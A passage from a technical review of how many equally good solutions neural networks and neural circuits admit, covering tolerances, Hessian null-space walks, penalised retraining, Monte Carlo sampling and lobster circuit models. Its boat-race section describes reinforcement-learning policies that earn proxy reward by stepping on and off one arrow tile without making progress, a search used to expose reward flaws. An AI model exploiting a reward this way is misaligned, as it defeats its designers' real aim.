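A range means little without its tolerance. In the two-weight network with a² + w² ≤ 5, the ranges on the positive branch grow as follows:

| ε | w | aw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 2 |
| 0.005 | 0.94 to 2.03 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 to 2.19 | 1 to 2.5 |

At ε = 2, the solution set includes the network with both weights at zero, whose output doesn't depend on its input. The two branches then join, so the sign of w can change along a continuous path of networks that all count as solutions.

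There is no standard tolerance. Fisher and colleagues allowed the loss to rise by about a tenth. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which studies networks that predict human-readable concepts before giving an answer, uses ε = 0.03, equivalent to about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on both the concepts and the task. Mahadevan and Schilling argued that biological systems call for larger tolerances than engineering does, because they don't have to operate exactly at the optimum. The growth rates mentioned earlier, measured at 60% to 80% of the computed maximum, support this argument. In the example with two routes, a drop to 80% of the maximum is enough to make either route dispensable.

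Sampling error provides a more principled minimum. Researchers measure the loss on n examples, but they usually care about the average loss on all data of the same kind. Fisher and colleagues proved that, to cover every model within ε on that average with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to search the sample with the larger tolerance

ε′ = ε + 2B·√(ln(2/δ)/2n)

where B limits how much a model's loss can differ from the reference model's on any one example. If the loss is the error rate, B is 1. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.027, so even for ε = 0 the search must include models that make 2.7 percentage points more errors on the sample than the reference. The result applies to any readout that one can compute exactly from the model, such as a weight or the output for a given input. But it requires the true minimum and maximum over the sample's solution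 set, so an inner bound from a deep network does not come with this guarantee.

One can also repeat the analysis at several tolerances. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranked features by importance using the best tree, the best 100 trees and at least 10,000 trees. On the bank data set, the correlation with the largest set's ranking was −0.22 for the best tree and 0.64 for the best 100 trees, which also gave the same top five features as the largest set. Even when the ranking is stable, the range may not be, because adding models can widen it but never narrow it. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) found that existing importance measures computed over Rashomon sets are also unstable when the data change.

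### What separate ranges hide

The extremes of different readouts usually come from different solutions. In the two-weight network with a² + w² ≤ 5, both a and w range from 1 to 2 on the positive branch. But a = w = 1 gives a loss of 0.5 and a = w = 2 gives a loss of 2, so neither pair is a solution. Similarly, at 80% of the optimum, either metabolic route can be idle, but a cell with both idle would make no product.

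Redundancy makes this problem common. When Donnelly and colleagues removed one prototype from a classifier, the weight on another roughly doubled to compensate, although the two looked fairly different. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) found two correlated features that near-optimal models could use almost interchangeably. If the range of reliance on each of two such features includes zero, a researcher might drop both and lose information that every good model needs.

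Fisher and colleagues suggest a second measure for correlated variables. Age and wealth, for instance, may both predict promotion and give a model much of the same information. To measure what only wealth contributes, they shuffle its values among people of the same age. This separates unique from shared information, but when a variable has no unique contribution, the model may still need either it or another variable.

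One remedy is to study the readouts jointly. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) represents each good model as a point whose coordinates are its reliance on every variable, so the shape of the resulting cloud shows trade-offs between variables. For metabolism, *Genome-scale in silico models of E. coli have multiple equivalent phenotypic states* (2004) identifies groups of reactions whose fluxes are correlated across alternate optima. Researchers who already suspect a trade-off can minimise and maximise a combination of the readouts, such as the sum of the two routes or the product aw.

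## How can a trained network be searched for alternative solutions?

Ordinary retraining finds alternative solutions at random. A researcher can instead move a trained network's weights along flat directions, or train a new network with a penalty for resembling the first. Either method can be used to look for a particular kind of alternative, such as a network with a very different *representation*, the hidden activity it produces for a set of inputs.

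### Walking along flat directions

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, developed the first method. They call the starting network the *anchor* and write its weights as θ₀. To keep a new network's outputs close to the anchor's, they define a *function-matching loss*:

L(θ) = ½ · average of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ₀(x)‖²

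The average runs over a fixed collection of inputs, the *probe set*. At the anchor, both L and its slope are zero, so the Hessian of L shows which small weight changes alter the outputs and which barely do. The search then repeats three steps:

1. Move the weights a short distance within the flat directions, whose eigenvalues lie below a small fraction of the largest one (between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³, depending on the experiment).
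2. Take several gradient-descent steps on L to bring the outputs back towards the anchor's.
3. If the loss is still above a ceiling, undo the move, shorten the step and recompute the Hessian.

The search also recomputes the Hessian periodically, because a direction that is flat at the anchor may be sharp further along.

In the two-weight network, the search can start from the anchor a = 2, w = 1. The flat direction there is (2, −1), and moving by a fifth of that vector gives a = 2.4, w = 0.8. The product aw falls from 2 to 1.92 because the hyperbola of solutions curves away from the straight step. One restoring step of size 0.1 raises the product to 1.97, and a second raises it to 1.99. Repeating the flat move and the restoring steps traces the hyperbola.

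To steer the walk, one chooses a quantity φ to increase, such as the difference from the anchor's representation. Following its gradient ∇φ directly would soon ruin the outputs, so the search moves in the direction

d = (I + H/μ)⁻¹ ∇φ

where I is the identity matrix. This multiplies the part of ∇φ along each eigenvector of the Hessian by 1/(1 + λ/μ), where λ is that eigenvector's eigenvalue. If λ is far below μ, the factor is close to 1. If λ is 100 times μ, it is about 1%. Suppose we want to increase w in the two-weight network. The gradient of φ = w is 0 for a and 1 for w, the Hessian's eigenvalues at the anchor are 5 and 0, and with μ = 0.05 the formula gives a step of −0.40 for a and 0.21 for w. So a falls as w rises, which keeps the product nearly constant.

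For a network with 22 million weights, the Hessian H would fill about two petabytes. The search never stores H because it only uses the product of H with a given vector. It also replaces H with JᵀJ, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The two are equal at the anchor, and JᵀJ has no negative eigenvalues anywhere.

Huang and colleagues hold the network's outputs fixed rather than its task loss because training stops before the slope of the task loss reaches zero. A step along a direction without curvature can therefore still increase the loss. In a test along the worst such direction, a walk designed to preserve the task loss increased it about tenfold, while a walk that matched the original outputs kept it within 10% of its original value. Matching outputs is also a stricter condition than matching loss, so an output-matching walk that stays within the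 loss tolerance explores only part of the solution set and gives an inner bound on a readout's range.

### Eight memories without eight fixed points

The first experiment used the 3-bit flip-flop task. Three input channels occasionally carry a pulse of +1 or −1, and each of three outputs must hold the value of the last pulse on its channel. The network therefore has to remember 2³ = 8 combinations. Trained recurrent networks typically store each one at a *stable fixed point*, a pattern of hidden activity that persists without input and that the network returns to after a small disturbance. The eight points form the corners of a cube.

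Huang and colleagues trained networks of 64 tanh units on this task and started walks from five of them. One unsteered walk reached a network in which all eight fixed points had disappeared. The hidden activity kept drifting between pulses, but it stayed within eight separate regions, one for each memory. Most of the drift was in directions that the output weights ignore, so the outputs stayed steady and accuracy remained above 99.9%. Reordering the units or flipping their signs could not have removed the fixed points, because those changes only relabel the hidden activity.

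*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), a common similarity score, would not have shown the difference. For each of two networks, CKA tabulates how similar the responses to different inputs are, then compares the two tables. It equals 1 if the tables match up to scale. By this score, the unsteered walks ended about as far from their anchors as separately trained networks are from one another. Walks steered to reduce CKA went much further while changing the weights less.

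Another walk shrank the outgoing weights of as many units as possible. Huang and colleagues could then delete 53 of the 64 units, and the remaining 11 still performed the task with 100% accuracy, though at a slightly higher loss. The number of units involved in the computation is therefore not identifiable either.

Whether all these networks count as solutions depends on how much loss is tolerated. Training had stopped at a loss below 5 × 10⁻⁵, but the walks allowed a loss of up to 10⁻², 200 times that threshold. Huang and colleagues therefore resumed ordinary training from the steered endpoints. The loss fell, and the networks kept the properties they had gained during the walks.

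### A vision network with rearranged similarities

The second anchor was a vision transformer with 22 million weights, trained to sort images into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The walk preserved the anchor's outputs on 512 photographs of places and reduced the highest CKA between any layer of the anchor and any layer of the new network.

The weights changed by only 1.3% in norm, yet the new representation was less similar to the anchor's than were the representations of seven other trained vision models and an untrained network. Accuracy on ImageNet, which the walk had not used, fell by less than one percentage point. The symmetries inside attention heads cannot explain the change, because they do not alter the activity passed between layers. General damage cannot explain it either, because CKA stayed above 0.98 when Huang and colleagues added enough random noise to the weights to cause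 the same loss of accuracy.

A low CKA does not prove that the original computation is gone, however, as *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2025) explains. If a network keeps k dimensions of activity intact and adds strong random activity in other dimensions, which the output ignores, its CKA over P inputs falls to at most about √(k/P). With k = 5 and P = 512, that is 0.1, although everything the original network used is still there. Huang and colleagues found that a second score, based on which images are nearest neighbours, also fell, but irrelevant activity would scramble the neighbours too.

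Huang and colleagues also steered in the opposite direction, moving the small network towards a larger vision transformer. Averaged over layers, CKA between the two rose from 0.78 to 0.96, while the small network kept 96% of its own predictions on the images that constrained the walk. This is harder to explain by irrelevant activity, because adding it would not make one network resemble another. What two separately trained networks compute therefore does not determine how similar their representations are. This matters for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow and their tasks get harder. Huang and colleagues suggest that the convergence may come partly from training, which samples only a narrow part of the solution set.

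The same freedom affects comparisons with brains. Brain-Score measures how well a linear map from a network's hidden activity predicts recordings from monkey visual cortex. For a 22-million-weight transformer, Huang and colleagues moved this score between 0.546 and 0.627 on held-out images with little change in the outputs. That range is slightly wider than the spread across seven architectures. For the top model on the Brain-Score leaderboard, the range was 0.10 on the data used for steering but only 0.04 on new images and recording sites, so part of the 0.10 range reflects fitting to particular recordings.

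### A boat race without progress

In reinforcement learning, a network called a *policy* chooses actions to maximise the total reward, or *return*. Many sequences of actions can earn the same return, so the objective may not determine even the network's behaviour.

The boat race is a small grid with a ring of eight tiles, four of them marked with arrows. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward, and entering an arrow tile clockwise adds 3. This reward is a proxy for the designer's real aim, clockwise progress. A full lap takes eight moves and yields 12 − 8 = 4, or 0.5 per move. Stepping off an arrow tile and back onto it takes two moves and yields 3 − 2 = 1, also 0.5 per move, so shuffling back and forth earns the same proxy reward per move as racing.

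Huang and colleagues trained ten policies on true progress, and all ten learned to circle the track. Starting from each policy, they then searched for another that preserved the proxy return but whose actions were as different as possible. Three searches ended in policies that stepped on and off a single arrow tile and made no net progress.

The researchers already knew of this exploit but gave the search no description of it. The search can therefore reveal a flaw in a reward without anyone specifying it in advance. The other seven searches missed the exploit, although the same reward permits it, so a search that finds no flaw is weak evidence that the reward is sound.

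### Training a network to be different

Qian and Pehlevan use retraining instead of a walk. They first train a reference network on a task, then train a second network from new starting weights with the loss

L′ = L + λ · S(R₂, R₁)

Here L is the task loss, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and R₁ and R₂ are the hidden activities of the reference and the new network. The score S is the *linear predictivity*, the share of R₁ that the best linear map from R₂ can reproduce. Training can then penalize a third network for resembling either of the first two, and so on.

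Before computing S, the method removes the part of each network's activity that the output weights read. Any two networks with correct outputs must share that part, so penalising the overlap would work against the task. The method also predicts the reference network's activity from the new network's, rather than the reverse. Otherwise the new network could lower S by copying the reference solution and adding irrelevant activity, as it could with CKA.

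They compared networks of 128 units on the flip-flop task, context-dependent integration and MemoryPro. Context-dependent integration, which Turner and colleagues also used, requires adding up whichever of two signals a cue selects. MemoryPro requires remembering an angle and reporting it later.

| task | how ordinary networks store information | how the first penalised network stores it |
| --- | --- | --- |
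| context-dependent integration | two lines of fixed points, one per context | oscillations around unstable fixed points |
| 3-bit flip-flop | eight stable fixed points | oscillations, with no stable fixed point for any memory |
| MemoryPro | a ring of fixed points | a pattern that rotates during the wait |

All 40 ordinary networks trained on context-dependent integration, with ten random seeds at each of four scales of starting weights, had the two lines of fixed points. The penalised networks show that at least some of this uniformity comes from training, although Turner and colleagues had suspected that the task itself causes it.

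But the alternatives were often slightly worse. Ordinary networks usually had lower error under the training conditions, and the second penalised network on MemoryPro seems simply to have learned the task less well. A strict tolerance would exclude some of these networks from the solution set, so they are weaker evidence of degeneracy than alternatives that match the original loss.

A penalised network could lower its predictivity score partly by dropping information that the reference network had no need to keep. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed linear networks and found that function and representation can change independently. One network may carry information about irrelevant inputs that another discards, and a linear map cannot recover that information from the second network. Such a loss may have lowered the score in context-dependent integration,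 where the first penalised network represented the ignored signal less consistently. It would not explain the switch from lines of fixed points to oscillations, which Qian and Pehlevan established separately by analysing the dynamics.

Huang and colleagues compared their walk with penalised training on the flip-flop task. At every level of task loss, the walk reached a lower CKA with the anchor. The penalised run exceeded the loss ceiling within 20 steps, changed most while its loss was high, and then recovered. This comparison doesn't settle which method is better in general, because the penalty was on CKA and the run did not start from new weights, as Qian and Pehlevan's procedure requires.

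The two methods can also be combined. A walk stays in the region connected to its anchor, such as one branch of the hyperbola, whereas retraining can start anywhere. Huang and colleagues alternated the two on the flip-flop task, each time pushing the new network away from all earlier ones. The chain of eight networks included some that stored their memories without any stable fixed point and one with more fixed points than memories. The dynamics of each new network differed more from those of every earlier one than the dynamics of two ordinary training runs differ from each other.

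### Where the match breaks down

A search controls the outputs only on its probe set, so Huang and colleagues checked the vision transformer on other images, including sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet categories. For comparison, they repeated the last stage of the anchor's training with new random seeds. The networks found by reducing CKA matched the anchor's predictions on about as many images as these reruns did, and generally on more. Networks found by changing the nearest neighbours matched them less often, on about 85% of ordinary ImageNet images and about 60% of sketches. A larger probe set preserved the outputs better but took proportionally more computation.

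The flip-flop networks differed more clearly outside the training conditions. The network from the CKA-steered walk recovered less well from disturbances to its hidden activity. Another walk, steered to change the dynamics, produced a network whose memories drifted during long waits. The network without fixed points made more errors than the anchor when pulses were stronger than in training.

Some alternatives are more robust, though. Qian and Pehlevan found penalised networks that outperformed ordinary ones when the inputs were very noisy. Huang and colleagues also started a search from a policy that steers a simulated fly to the source of an odour. The original policy steers the fly straight into the plume, while the alternative steers it along the plume's edge. When the odour was sparse or the wind noisy, the original failed in every trial and the alternative succeeded in some.

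Networks that compute exactly the same function can still differ in how robust they are to noise. In the two-weight network, suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 enters at the hidden unit. The output weight a multiplies this noise, so its standard deviation at the output is 0.4 if a = 4 and 0.05 if a = 0.5, although both networks compute 2x without noise. *Synaptic balancing* (2021) demonstrates the same effect in non-linear recurrent networks that differ only by a rescaling.

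### Do solutions that training never reaches matter?

These searches may produce networks that nobody would ever train, but such networks can still refute a claim about all possible solutions. If the claim is that a task requires fixed points, one good network without them refutes it, however the researcher found that network. It doesn't refute the claim that networks trained in the ordinary way tend to use fixed points. The 40 ordinary runs on context-dependent integration support that second claim. If 8% of runs ended in some other solution, the chance of seeing none in 40 independent runs would be only about 4%.

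The second kind of claim holds only for the training procedure used, because a solution that one procedure never reaches can be the usual result of another. None of the ten boat-race policies trained on true progress used the exploit, but policies trained on the proxy reward find it by themselves, which is why Huang and colleagues avoided training on that reward.

Gradient descent can also stay near such a solution when training starts there. When Huang and colleagues resumed training from the steered flip-flop networks, the weights settled nearby and did not move back towards the anchor. Ordinary runs apparently miss these solutions because of where they start and the path they follow.

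The gap between the two claims matters especially in neuroscience, because brains probably don't learn by the procedure used to train these networks. Qian and Pehlevan cite work by Pagan and colleagues in which a large population of trained networks covered only a small region of the set of solutions compatible with neural recordings. Recordings also show that activity during memory tasks can change continuously, as it does in the penalised networks. On context-dependent integration, however, the ordinary networks match the evidence better. They represent the signals in a stable, linear form, as does neural activity recorded from animals on similar tasks, while the penalised networks largely do not. Qian and Pehlevan argue that unrealistic alternatives are still useful, because without them researchers cannot investigate when and why the simple solution matches biology.

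## How are ensembles of equally good solutions sampled, and what do they show?

A variability analysis finds the lowest and highest values a readout can take, and a steered search finds unusual networks. To learn how common a value is, or which readouts vary together, researchers need an *ensemble*, a collection of equally good networks drawn from the solution set by a stated procedure. The choice of procedure affects the results because each procedure makes some solutions more likely to be drawn than others.

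### Retraining from many seeds

The easiest way to sample an ensemble is to train the same network design many times from different random starting weights (seeds) and keep every run that reaches the required loss. The ensemble then contains the solutions that training tends to find, which may be a small part of the solution set.

In the two-weight network f(x) = awx, whose optima satisfy aw = 2, we can work out this preference exactly. Training with very small steps keeps a² − w² constant. If both starting weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, a² − w² is close to zero, and nearly every run ends very near (√2, √2) or (−√2, −√2). The size of w then has a standard deviation of only about 0.004. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1, sizes from about 1.1 to 1.8 are common. A researcher who tried only small starting weights might wrongly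 conclude that the task fixes the size of w.

Seed ensembles can still reveal structure that no single network would show. Turner and colleagues trained 10,000 two-unit networks whose activity had to reach a given point in two dimensions. This imposed two conditions on four weights, so two dimensions of freedom should remain. A plane through the weights of three trained networks captured 94% of the variation in weights across all the networks, and the best possible plane captured 95%.

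Training with more seeds makes an ensemble less likely to miss a rare type of solution, but it won't add solutions that training never reaches, such as some of those Huang and colleagues found by steering.

### Trying parameters without training

Researchers can also sample solutions without training, by choosing parameters at random or from a grid, simulating each network, and keeping those that pass a test. The best-known example comes from neuroscience.

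Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) modelled a circuit in the lobster's stomach nervous system that produces the *pyloric rhythm*, a repeating cycle in which three kinds of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order. Their model had a pacemaker neuron and two follower neurons, LP and PY, connected by seven inhibitory synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in their electrical properties. Each of four synapses could take one of five strengths, from 0 to 100 nanosiemens (nS), and each of the three synapses onto PY could take one of six. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations (5⁶ × 6⁴), which took several months.

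| test | circuits that passed | share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| 15 features of the rhythm within the range seen in lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The 15 features included the length of the cycle and of each burst. Each feature had to fall within two standard deviations of its average in recordings from 99 lobsters.

Even among circuits that passed the strictest test, the parameters varied widely. All 150 combinations of neurons could produce a passing rhythm, and six of the seven synapses occurred at every strength the researchers tried. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which exceeded 3 nS in only 0.1% of passing circuits and never exceeded 30 nS. This synapse is also weak in the animal.

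Prinz and colleagues then picked one fast, one medium and one slow circuit, and looked for others within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 circuits respectively. Most synapse strengths still covered their full range, but the pacemaker did not, because circuits of different speeds used different versions of it. The pacemaker's own rhythm apparently largely determines the circuit's speed.

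A full range can exaggerate how freely a synapse's strength can vary, however, since it requires only one successful circuit at each strength. How often each strength occurs is more informative. The pacemaker has both a fast and a slow synapse onto PY. In the successful circuits, the fast synapse was about equally likely to have any of its six strengths, but the slow one was usually strong. In recordings from real lobsters, the slow synapse also tends to be strong.

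These results prove that the rhythm does not determine the model's parameters, but they do not establish that the circuits of real lobsters vary as widely. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich asked whether databases of simulated circuits can settle such questions. Prinz and colleagues themselves gave one reason for caution. Some of their circuits passed with one or more synapses set to zero, but earlier work had found that seemingly redundant synapses can keep the rhythm regular when the neurons are chaotic in isolation. None of the model neurons was chaotic, so the simulations could not show whether a real circuit needs those synapses.

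Other searches have been similarly large or have led to similar conclusions. Doloc-Mihu and Calabrese (2012), in *Exploring the relationships between neuronal parameters and network activity*, ran 10,485,760 simulations of a model of the leech heartbeat circuit, varying eight parameters. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* used artificial evolution to find small recurrent networks with a pyloric rhythm. Seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the permitted range, even though all the networks had similar timing. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives a general reason for such results: a circuit has far more parameters than its output has dimensions, so many settings must produce similar activity.

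An exhaustive search is impossible for most artificial networks. With 100 weights and only two values for each, there are already about 10³⁰ combinations.

### Sampling with a temperature

Methods from statistical physics search more efficiently and also specify how probable each solution should be. They aim to draw weights θ with probability proportional to

exp(−U(θ)/T), where U(θ) = L(θ) + ½k|θ|²

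This is the *Boltzmann distribution*, where U is the energy, L is the loss, and k sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. The *temperature* T acts as a soft tolerance. At T = 0.01, a setting whose energy is 0.01 above another's is 2.7 times less likely, and one whose energy is 0.1 higher is about 22,000 times less likely. The penalty, or some other limit on the weights, is necessary in the two-weight network because its low-loss band has infinite area, so the probabilities could not otherwise add up to 1.

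A sampler could propose small random changes to the weights and accept or reject each one according to the change in energy. In a network with thousands of weights, though, most random changes of any useful size raise the loss. *Hybrid Monte Carlo*, also known as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, uses the gradient to propose better ones. Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, describe the procedure, which treats the weights as the position of a particle that moves over a landscape of height U:

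1. Give the particle a random momentum p. If every weight has mass 1, each component of p comes from a normal distribution with variance T.
2. Follow the particle for a fixed time in many small steps. It speeds up as it moves downhill and slows down as it climbs.
3. Calculate the total energy H = U + ½|p|² at the start and at the end, and call the difference ΔH. Accept the new weights with probability min(1, exp(−ΔH/T)). Otherwise keep the old weights and count them again.
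4. Return to step 1.

A real particle without friction would conserve H, so the sampler would accept every proposal. The simulated particle moves in finite steps, which introduce small errors in H that step 3 corrects for. At T = 0.01, the sampler accepts a proposal with an error of 0.005 with probability 61%, but one with an error of 0.05 with probability below 1%. The steps must therefore be short, and each one requires the gradient of the loss on the whole training set.

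Researchers discard the early part of a run, the *burn-in*, because it still reflects the starting point. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025), which samples networks with several layers, also adjusts the length of the particle's path during the run by repeatedly doubling it, up to a set limit. Ten doublings allow up to 1,023 small steps for one proposal.

*Langevin sampling* drops the accept-or-reject step. Its simplest version adds noise to ordinary gradient descent:

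θ ← θ − η∇U(θ) + √(2ηT)·ξ

Here η is the step size and ξ is fresh random noise with variance 1 for each weight. Each update takes little computation, but the samples follow the Boltzmann distribution exactly only in the limit as η approaches zero.

### Has the sampler converged?

If a sampler works, runs from different starting points should eventually give the same distribution. Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues tested this by measuring the *cosine similarity* between weight vectors, both within a run and between runs. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If two samples from the same run are typically more similar than two from different runs, each run is still sampling only the area around its starting point.

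They applied this check to a network with 1,000 inputs and 50 hidden ReLU units, each with its own 20 inputs. The output weights were fixed at +1 or −1. The network had to memorise random yes-or-no labels for random inputs, so the difficulty depended on α, the number of examples divided by the number of trainable weights. Gradient descent stopped finding perfect solutions at an α of about 1.8, the *interpolation threshold*, although in theory such solutions exist up to about 2.65.

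Just below the threshold, the sampler did not achieve both high accuracy and good coverage of the solutions at the same temperature. At low temperature, every sampled network classified all the examples correctly, but the similarity was close to 1 within a run and only about 0.63 between runs, so the runs had not converged. At intermediate temperatures, both similarities were about 0.6, but the networks misclassified up to 30% of the examples. Those samples describe a well-defined distribution, but it is not a distribution over perfect solutions.

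The low-temperature runs stayed apart even though their solutions were connected. Zambon and colleagues started two copies of the network at different solutions and ran both samplers together. They added a "ratchet" force that acted only when the copies moved further apart than their closest distance so far. The force preserved any approach the copies made by chance, without pushing them closer together. This method found winding paths along which the training error stayed at zero, even though the straight lines between the same solutions crossed high barriers.

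From these paths and a further search, they inferred that the solution set is spiky. The solutions from gradient descent lie towards the tips of the spikes, which join in a narrow central region. Solutions in that region had a similarity of about 0.90 to one another, compared with about 0.6 for solutions from gradient descent. Retraining this network from many seeds would therefore have produced only solutions near the tips and would not have revealed the central region. The spikes also appeared when a similar network learned to distinguish cats from dogs in about 820 photographs, though the landscape was more rugged and the central region larger.

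Far below the threshold, at α = 0.2, the sampler did not get stuck at any temperature tested. Spare capacity makes this solution set both larger and easier to sample.

Runs can give similar results and still miss some of the solutions. In the two-weight network, low-temperature runs that all start on the positive branch will give similar results for w without ever reaching the negative branch, so starting points should be as varied as possible.

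### What to do with symmetric copies

A sampler that misses the negative branch loses no information about which functions the networks compute, because each negative solution computes the same function as a positive one. Including both branches can even cause trouble when solutions are averaged, since the average of w is then zero, which is not a solution. Similarly, if a sampler visited every reordering of the units in a hidden layer equally often, all the units would have identical average weights, and the average network would be useless.

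Researchers can deal with the copies in several ways:

- They can choose a design without them. In the network of Zambon and colleagues, each hidden unit has different inputs, so no two units are interchangeable, and the fixed output weights rule out rescaling.
- They can convert every sample to a standard form, for instance by sorting the units by bias or matching them to the units of a reference network.
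- They can restrict the analysis to readouts that are the same in every copy, such as aw. They should then check convergence on those readouts too, since two runs can disagree about individual weights merely because they have settled in different copies.

Reorderings and sign flips can be safely removed in this way. In networks without redundant units, they give every function the same number of copies, so keeping one copy of each function does not change the functions' proportions.

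Rescaling is different, because some functions occupy more of weight space than others. For example, among positive weights with a² + w² ≤ 5, networks with aw = 1.9 and aw = 2.1 have the same loss, but the same small change in aw covers about 28% more area around 1.9. Sampling the weights therefore favours the smaller product. If we reduce each network to its product before sampling, this preference disappears. Both procedures are valid, but only the first accounts for how much weight space each function occupies.

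### The answer depends on the measure

This is one case of a general difficulty. To say that a readout has a certain average across the solution set, we need a *measure*, a rule for how much weight each part of the set receives. With a² + w² ≤ 5, the exact optima on the positive branch have w between 1 and 2. Three reasonable procedures give different averages:

| procedure | mean of w | mean of a | aw |
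| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w uniform between 1 and 2 | 1.50 | 1.39 | 2 |
| log w uniform | 1.44 | 1.44 | 2 |
| training from very small starting weights | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |

The first procedure treats the two weights differently, since a = 2/w is not uniform when w is. Low-temperature sampling gives the same distribution as the second procedure if all pairs (a, w) inside the limit are equally likely beforehand. A narrow band around aw = 2 has a width in the direction of a that is proportional to 1/w, so the density of w is also proportional to 1/w, and log w is therefore uniform.

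The differences can be larger for other readouts. For example, w is greater than a, so that the first connection amplifies the input more than the second, in 59% of solutions with w uniform and 50% with log w uniform. Loosening the limit to a² + w² ≤ 10 raises the first figure to 69% and leaves the second unchanged. The product is 2 in every case, since an identifiable readout does not depend on the measure. The ends of a readout's range do not depend on it either, as long as the measure gives some weight to every part of the solution set.

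The 2.2% in the lobster study also depends on the measure. Prinz and colleagues spaced the synapse strengths roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so half of their circuits had an LP-to-PY synapse of 3 nS or less. If they had drawn that strength uniformly between 0 and 100 nS, only 3% of circuits would have had such a weak synapse, and far fewer circuits overall would probably have passed.

Zambon and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about the shape of the solution set when they changed the measure used to sample it. For an easy version of their task (α = 0.1), they calculated whether networks on the direct path between two solutions of equal size make errors. When they drew both solutions uniformly from all weights with zero training error, the networks in between made errors. But some solutions have a large *margin*, meaning that their outputs are far from the boundary between the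 two answers. The direct path from one of these to any other solution contains no errors, so Zambon and colleagues call the solution set star-shaped. Minimising the usual training loss for classification favours large margins, and low-temperature samples for that loss fall in the core of the star, where the direct paths between them contain no errors.

Whether two typical solutions have a direct error-free path between them depends on the definition of "typical". The calculation assumes an infinitely wide hidden layer and a simple structure for the solution set, but the simulated loss along such paths matched the theory more closely as the networks grew.

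### Reading constraint off an ensemble

A narrow spread does not by itself show that the objective constrains a readout, because the readout may have had a narrow spread to begin with. One therefore has to compare the spread among solutions with the spread before imposing the objective. For the two-weight network, take all positive pairs with a² + w² ≤ 5 as the starting point and then keep those with a loss of at most 0.005:

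| readout | standard deviation before | standard deviation after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| w | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| aw | 0.64 | 0.06 |

The objective halves the spread of each weight but reduces the spread of their product elevenfold. If we shuffled the values of w among the solutions, a and w would each have the same spread as before, but their product would vary much more. Shuffling is therefore a simple way to test whether the objective constrains a combination of weights more tightly than the individual weights.

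In larger systems, nobody knows in advance which combinations of parameters to test. Researchers can instead look for directions in which the ensemble varies little. For example, most of the variation among Turner's networks lay in a plane, so the networks varied little in directions perpendicular to it. Finding such directions takes many samples, since even 15 parameters form 105 pairs. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* did not analyse relationships between parameters because its collection of evolved circuits was too small.

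Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, developed a comparison of this kind into a statistical test for biological data. They start from a *utility*, the quantity that the organism supposedly maximises, and give each parameter setting a probability proportional to

exp(β × utility)

At β = 0, every permitted setting is equally likely. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the settings with the highest utility. This is the Boltzmann distribution again, with utility in place of negative energy and β in place of 1/T. Among all distributions with the same average utility, it has the highest *entropy*, so it is as spread out as possible and builds in no other assumptions about the parameters.

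The loss of entropy, in bits, then measures the constraint. Losing one bit is like halving the permitted range. In a simulated population of neurons with two parameters each, the estimated β of 12.8 corresponded to a loss of 1.75 bits, which left about 30% of the parameter space. By the same measure, the six equally common strengths of the LP-to-PY synapse have an entropy of 2.6 bits. After the strictest test, 99.9% of the circuits had one of the three lowest strengths, so at most 1.6 bits remained, a loss of at least about one bit.

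Młynarski and colleagues test for optimality by asking whether some positive β explains the data significantly better than β = 0. A system can pass without being at the optimum if its utility is high compared with that of random settings.

They tested 250 neurons from the visual cortex of macaques against the theory of sparse coding, which holds that a neuron should respond strongly to a few natural images and hardly at all to the rest. They calculated the utility of each neuron's *receptive field*, the pattern of light and dark that it responds to, and compared it with the utilities of a million random patterns. Of the 250 neurons, 204 scored above 95% of the random patterns, compared with about 12 expected by chance. The neurons' average utility was 69% of the way from the random average to the maximum. The ensemble with the estimated β also matched the spatial correlations within the receptive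 fields better than ensembles with much higher or lower β. A distribution of near-optimal solutions therefore described these neurons better than the optimum did.

The test can also reject an objective. For 117 cells from the rat retina, average utility was 85% of the way to the maximum under predictive coding, a theory in which cells signal how the light differs from a prediction based on recent light. Under a rival theory, in which cells transmit the current light level as accurately as possible, the estimated β was negative, meaning the cells did worse than random settings would.

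Measuring spread alone would not have revealed this distinction. In one simulation, Młynarski and colleagues clustered the parameters tightly in a region of low utility. The estimated β was close to zero because the proposed objective did not explain the clustering. The test depends on the choice of utility and of the β = 0 baseline. Młynarski and colleagues note that a more flexible utility makes optimality easier to claim, and that the choice of parameters and their permitted range can affect the result.

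### How far does sampling scale?

Hybrid Monte Carlo becomes very slow when the training set is large, because every small step uses all the data. Ordinary training avoids this by estimating the gradient from a small random batch of examples. But the estimate is noisy, and in a sampler the noise acts like a higher temperature.

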